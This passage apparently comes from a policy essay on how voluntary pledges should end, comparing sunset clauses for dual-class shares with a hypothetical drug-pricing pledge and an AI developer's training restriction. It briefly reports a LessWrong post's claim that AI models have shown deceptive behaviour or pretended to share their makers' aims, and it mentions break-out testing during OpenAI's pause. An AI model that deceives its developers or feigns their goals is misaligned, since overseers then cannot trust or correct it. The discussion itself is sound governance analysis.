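The third premise is that the sides can extend an expiry date that comes too early. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors asked the US stock exchanges to require a seven-year limit on dual-class share structures, which shareholders could vote to extend by up to seven more years. R Street Institute's *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures* (2019) called this requirement "extremely unwise". Fisch and Solomon doubt that the vote would work, because the public shareholders would gain control by refusing the extension. A pledge can be extended only if the promisor agrees, and the promisor also gains by refusing.

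Legislatures have had the same experience with expiry dates. The US Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. It also set its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons to expire after ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. In both cases, the result depended on whether the people with the power to renew the law wanted to. Two laws are weak evidence, but a pledge looks more like the weapons ban, since the company that would have to renew it is usually better off letting it lapse, so the option to extend a pledge is a reliable safeguard only if someone other than the company can use it.

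### "It should end on an outside trigger"

1. Whoever decides when a pledge ends should gain nothing from the answer.
2. An outside body can meet that requirement and settle the matter.
3. An event can follow the reason for the pledge more closely than a date can.
4. So a pledge should end on an outside trigger.

Whoever decides that a pledge's end condition has been met may have no stake in the decision but also no concern for the people the pledge benefits, as the end of the WHO emergency showed. A drafter can reduce this problem by tying the pledge's end to a measurement, such as the number of new cases, instead of a status that officials grant for their own purposes.

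An outside body may also lose its independence once money depends on its decision. A small agency that publishes case counts may never have dealt with a drug company's lobbyists. It could also lose its funding or change how it counts. The pledge can name a substitute agency and fix the counting method at the start. Some risk of pressure would remain, but less than if the company decided for itself.

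A difficulty for the third premise is that events are imperfect substitutes too, because a badly chosen event may never happen. Yelp's founders lost their extra votes in 2016, when their stake fell below 10%, but the founder of Zynga, a games company, had 70 votes a share and could have kept control with less than 3% of the company. According to *Dual Class* (2025), almost four-fifths of 259 US dual-class companies had at least one sunset provision, but usually not the kind investors prefer. In an earlier version of their research, Kim and Michaely (2019) judged most such provisions ineffective.

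Fisch and Solomon still think event-based endings, although untested, are more promising than fixed dates. To avoid an ending based on ownership, a founder has to keep a large stake, which is what the other shareholders want. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Sunset Clauses Can Soften the Negative Effects of Tenure-Based Shareholder Voting* (2025) also favours ownership-based endings, for shares that gain votes the longer someone holds them. The same idea works for pledges, because a company's influence over the ending is no longer a problem if the company can use it only by doing what the beneficiaries want. For example, a drug company that pledges to sell at cost until cases fall can end the pledge sooner by treating more people.

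Conditional rules can also help people agree. *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules*, an article on how legislators can overcome deadlock, gives the example of a carbon tax that applies only if average temperatures rise by a set amount. People who doubt the science can accept the tax because they expect never to pay it. A company that expects an outbreak to end soon and a charity that expects it to last could likewise agree on a pledge tied to case numbers, though they couldn't easily agree on an end date.

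### "The promisor should judge"

1. The promisor knows most about the matter.
2. Nobody can specify the future well enough to write the ending in advance.
3. Companies would make fewer pledges without an exit.
4. So the promisor should judge when its pledge ends.

The first premise, that the company knows most, is true of its own costs and safeguards but false of many other things. A drug company, for example, doesn't know more than health agencies about how far a disease has spread. Where a company does know most, it can hand over its records. Defenders of the premise can reply that an engineer who has worked on a system for two years will notice things that a visitor with the same documents will miss. That is a good reason to let the company's engineers give evidence, but it doesn't show that the company should also decide whether the pledge ends.

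Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) proposes a partial answer to the problem of specifying the future. A company agrees in advance what it will do if its technology reaches a certain point. He gives the form as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", with a delay in deployment if necessary. Karnofsky presents this as a way to prepare for risks without slowing development unnecessarily. Nobody has to predict when a dangerous capability will appear, and the company bears little of the burden until it does.

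But somebody still has to describe X and Y correctly. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines commitments people might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI showed deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its makers' aims. The post argues that models have now done these things or nearly done them, that nobody knows the right mitigations, and that companies should therefore pause. Someone less worried could conclude that the imagined triggers were poor signs of danger. Either way, a company that had signed such a commitment would have reached the trigger (X) without knowing which mitigations (Y) it required.

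Drafters can reduce the problem by specifying a method instead of a list of dangers. The Straits Times reported that during its September pause, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool in widely used web software. No list of known flaws would have included it, but a requirement to let skilled attackers try to break out would have covered the search that found it. Where drafters can't specify the future, someone other than the promisor can fill the gap, as courts and arbitrators routinely do with contracts.

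The claim that companies would make fewer pledges without an exit is plausible. Adams and Ferreira note that founders who can't keep extra votes may raise less money from the public. Nobody seems to have measured the equivalent effect for pledges. More pledges aren't necessarily better, though. Suppose twenty companies would make a pledge if they could judge for themselves when it should end, and eight of them would end it halfway through. Beneficiaries would get the equivalent of sixteen full pledges. If only fifteen companies would accept an outside judge, but all of them kept their word, beneficiaries would get fifteen, so the free exit is slightly better. But if each early ending also harms the people who relied on the pledge, by a quarter of what a full pledge is worth, the total falls from sixteen to fourteen. So a free exit is easiest to defend for pledges that few people need to rely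 on.

### A medicine at cost "until the disease is under control"

Suppose an AI system discovers a medicine for a parasitic disease. Larkfield, the invented drug company, sells each course at cost, for $20 instead of $50, "until the disease is under control". New cases fall from 20 million in the first year to 12 million, 6 million, 3 million and 2 million in the next four. Every patient takes one course, whatever the price.

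If Larkfield decides when the disease is under control, it could say so once cases have fallen by half, and end the pledge after the third year. If an outside panel decides, and requires fewer than 4 million new cases for two years running, the pledge ends after the fifth. Ending it two years earlier would cost patients $150 million in total, because 5 million of them would each pay $30 more.

Larkfield would gain much more if it ended the pledge after the first year, collecting an extra $690 million over the next four years. The temptation to end it is therefore greatest at the start and shrinks as the disease recedes. A minimum term of three years would automatically remove $540 million of that gain.

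But cases may be low only because the medicine is cheap. At $50, some patients would go untreated and the disease could return. "Under control" should therefore mean that cases would stay low at the price charged after the pledge ends. One solution is to restore the at-cost price if cases rise above the threshold again.

Suppose nobody decides whether the pledge ends, because the agency that counts cases loses its funding in the fourth year. If the pledge ends by default, patients pay more because of an unrelated budget cut. If it continues by default, Larkfield forgoes $90 million that year and less in the next. That favours continuing, but a company could reasonably refuse a default that might bind it for decades.

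If a rival introduces a second medicine at $20 while Larkfield's pledge is in force, the pledge hardly matters any more. If the rival charges $45, patients still save $25 with Larkfield, so the rival's arrival is no reason to stop. A harder problem arises if Larkfield's low price discourages anyone from developing a second medicine, which patients would need if the parasite became resistant. Governments could pay for that research directly, but a known end date for the pledge would also help a rival plan.

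If the AI system made the discovery cheaply, Larkfield has less to recover and a weaker claim to ending the pledge early. The effect is small, though, because clinical trials are still needed and usually cost much more than the discovery.

### No larger model "until safeguards are adequate"

Suppose a developer called Brackwell promises not to train a larger AI model "until safeguards are adequate". Another month of work on the safeguards would cost $100 million and remove the remaining risk of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. Counting all the damage, the month is worth the cost if the risk is above 0.1%.

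If Brackwell judges, it may use a different threshold even if it is completely honest, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If Brackwell would bear only $5 billion of the damage, the extra month is worth it to the company only if the risk is above 2%. If it knew the risk was 1%, it would start training, while someone who cared about all the damage would wait. This seems to me the most serious problem with the argument that the promisor should judge because it knows most, since knowing more about the risk doesn't make a company count other people's losses.

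An outside evaluator will know less, but one that used the 0.1% threshold and underestimated the risk by a factor of five would still wait whenever the true risk was above 0.5%. It would have to underestimate the risk by a factor of more than twenty to be more permissive than Brackwell. It could also overestimate the risk and delay useful work, a drawback that these figures leave out.

If nobody decides, the reason may be that Brackwell hasn't given the evaluator access to the model. If silence counted as approval, Brackwell would benefit from withholding access. Continuing the restriction until there is a decision gives Brackwell a reason to cooperate, but it also means a slow evaluator could prolong the restriction. A deadline for the evaluator and a named substitute would help.

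If a rival moves first, Brackwell's restraint may protect people less, depending on whether the two companies' systems share the same flaws. Automatically releasing Brackwell from its pledge would be dangerous, because a false rumour about one developer could free every developer with the same clause. The pledge could instead require the evaluator to decide, within 30 days of the rival's move, whether Brackwell's training would now reduce the overall risk.

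Brackwell could also rewrite its promise as an if-then commitment, under which it would stop training larger models only if a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. This promise would be easier to accept, but it would cover only the dangers Brackwell has listed.

### A clause built from its parts

The table sets out a clause for each company. The periods are illustrative.

| Part | Larkfield's medicine | Brackwell's training limit |
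|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Panel appointed by a health body | Outside evaluator, with a named substitute |
| Evidence | Published case counts, by a fixed method | Tests published before anyone runs them, and access to the model |
| Default if nobody decides | At-cost price continues until the long-stop date | Limit continues |
| Minimum term | Three years | Six months |
| Long-stop date | Ten years, when the pledge ends | Two years, when a public review begins |
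| Notice | Twelve months | Thirty days before training starts |
| Protection for those who relied | Existing orders keep their price | Customers may leave without penalty |
| Published reasons | Panel's decision and the case figures | Evaluator's decision and the test results, without dangerous details |
| Amendment | Improvements at once; reductions only for new buyers | Stricter limits at once; looser ones only if the evaluator agrees |

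**The decision-maker** needs money that the promisor can't cut off. Larkfield and Brackwell could each pay the full cost into a separate account at the start. Larkfield would also need to sign a contract with the health body, and Brackwell with the evaluator, so that someone could sue.

**The minimum term** works best when a company would gain most by leaving its pledge in the early years, as Larkfield would. It is less effective for Brackwell, whose gain from leaving may grow as competitors advance.

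Notice and protection for those who relied on the pledge serve different purposes. Twelve months' notice gives a ministry time to look for another supplier, but a ministry that has already agreed a budget for next year's doses also needs the old price on that order. If the pledge is a patent permission, the clause should let registered manufacturers keep using the patent until the long-stop date, or pay them for what they lose.

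A pledge should state from the start how it can be amended, because by the time a company wants to change the terms, everyone has a stake in the answer. *Extending Dual Class Stock* makes a similar argument about founders' extra votes. Delaware courts have reviewed extensions of those votes afterward for fairness. In a recent case involving Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, the court deferred to the company because the extension had met a demanding approval procedure. The article questions whether either approach is practical and proposes that the original charter state the conditions for an extension.

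A company could fairly object that the full clause is a lot to accept for a promise it didn't have to make. Small pledges don't need it. If Larkfield promises one hospital a free month's supply, an end date and a sentence about existing orders are enough. The full clause makes sense when people will build factories, set budgets or accept risks because of the pledge.

### When silence should end a pledge

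Before the long-stop date, both promises stay in force unless someone decides otherwise. If nobody has decided by that date, Larkfield's pledge ends but Brackwell's restriction continues. The defaults differ because a wrong default would have different consequences in each case.

If Larkfield's pledge ends too early, buyers pay more until someone lowers the price again or finds the money. If it runs too long, Larkfield gives up more than it intended, and other companies may become reluctant to make similar promises. If Brackwell starts training too early, it may cause an accident that nobody can undo, and most of the damage may fall on people who had no part in the decision. When nobody has made a decision in Brackwell's case, it will often be because nobody has enough evidence that the safeguards work, which is a reason to wait.

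The case against treating the two differently is serious. Patients who can't afford a medicine may die, and a later price cut won't help them. Delaying AI can also lead to deaths, since Brackwell's next model might discover the medicine that Larkfield would sell. An endless restriction could also leave the field to less careful developers, or push Brackwell to openly retract its pledge, which would damage trust in all such promises.

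The objection about patients is right and justifies an exception. In countries where many patients couldn't pay $50, the at-cost price should continue after the long-stop date until the panel finds that another affordable supply exists. The objections about delay are a reason to keep safety restrictions narrow and make evaluators decide quickly, but they don't show that silence should count as evidence of safety.

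The objections suggest that how a pledge ends should depend on whether people can repair the harm it guards against. Silence at the long-stop date can end a developer's promise to keep a filter that blocks rude language, just as it can end a discount. But a limit meant to prevent a catastrophe should stay in place.

### The main cases and the clause

| Part | AstraZeneca's no-profit promise | Moderna's patent pledge | AGI clause, October 2025 | OpenAI's September 2026 pause |
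|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Unnamed in public; itself in Brazil | Unnamed | OpenAI, then a panel | OpenAI |
| Evidence | Unspecified expert advice | Unspecified | Unpublished test | Its own tests |
| Default if nobody decides | Continues in public; ends in Brazil | Unclear | Payments continue | Pause continues |
| Minimum term | Brazil only, to July 2021 | None | None published | None |
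| Long-stop date | None in public | None | 2030 for research methods | None |
| Notice | None promised | None | None published | News came 22 days after restart |
| Protection for those who relied | Existing orders kept their price | None for existing producers | Product rights survived AGI | None |
| Published reasons | A forecast | Supply no longer scarce | No published duty | Repairs listed afterwards |
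| Amendment | No rule | Free to change its mind | Both companies had to agree | No rule |

The clause protecting those who relied on a pledge would probably have done little for Pfizer and BioNTech, which had planned their production before Moderna made its pledge. A named decision-maker and a period of notice would have helped them, because they would have known who could end their permission and when they might begin to owe royalties. For OpenAI's pause, notice would have been the easiest improvement, since the company could have announced the restart beforehand without changing its safeguards.
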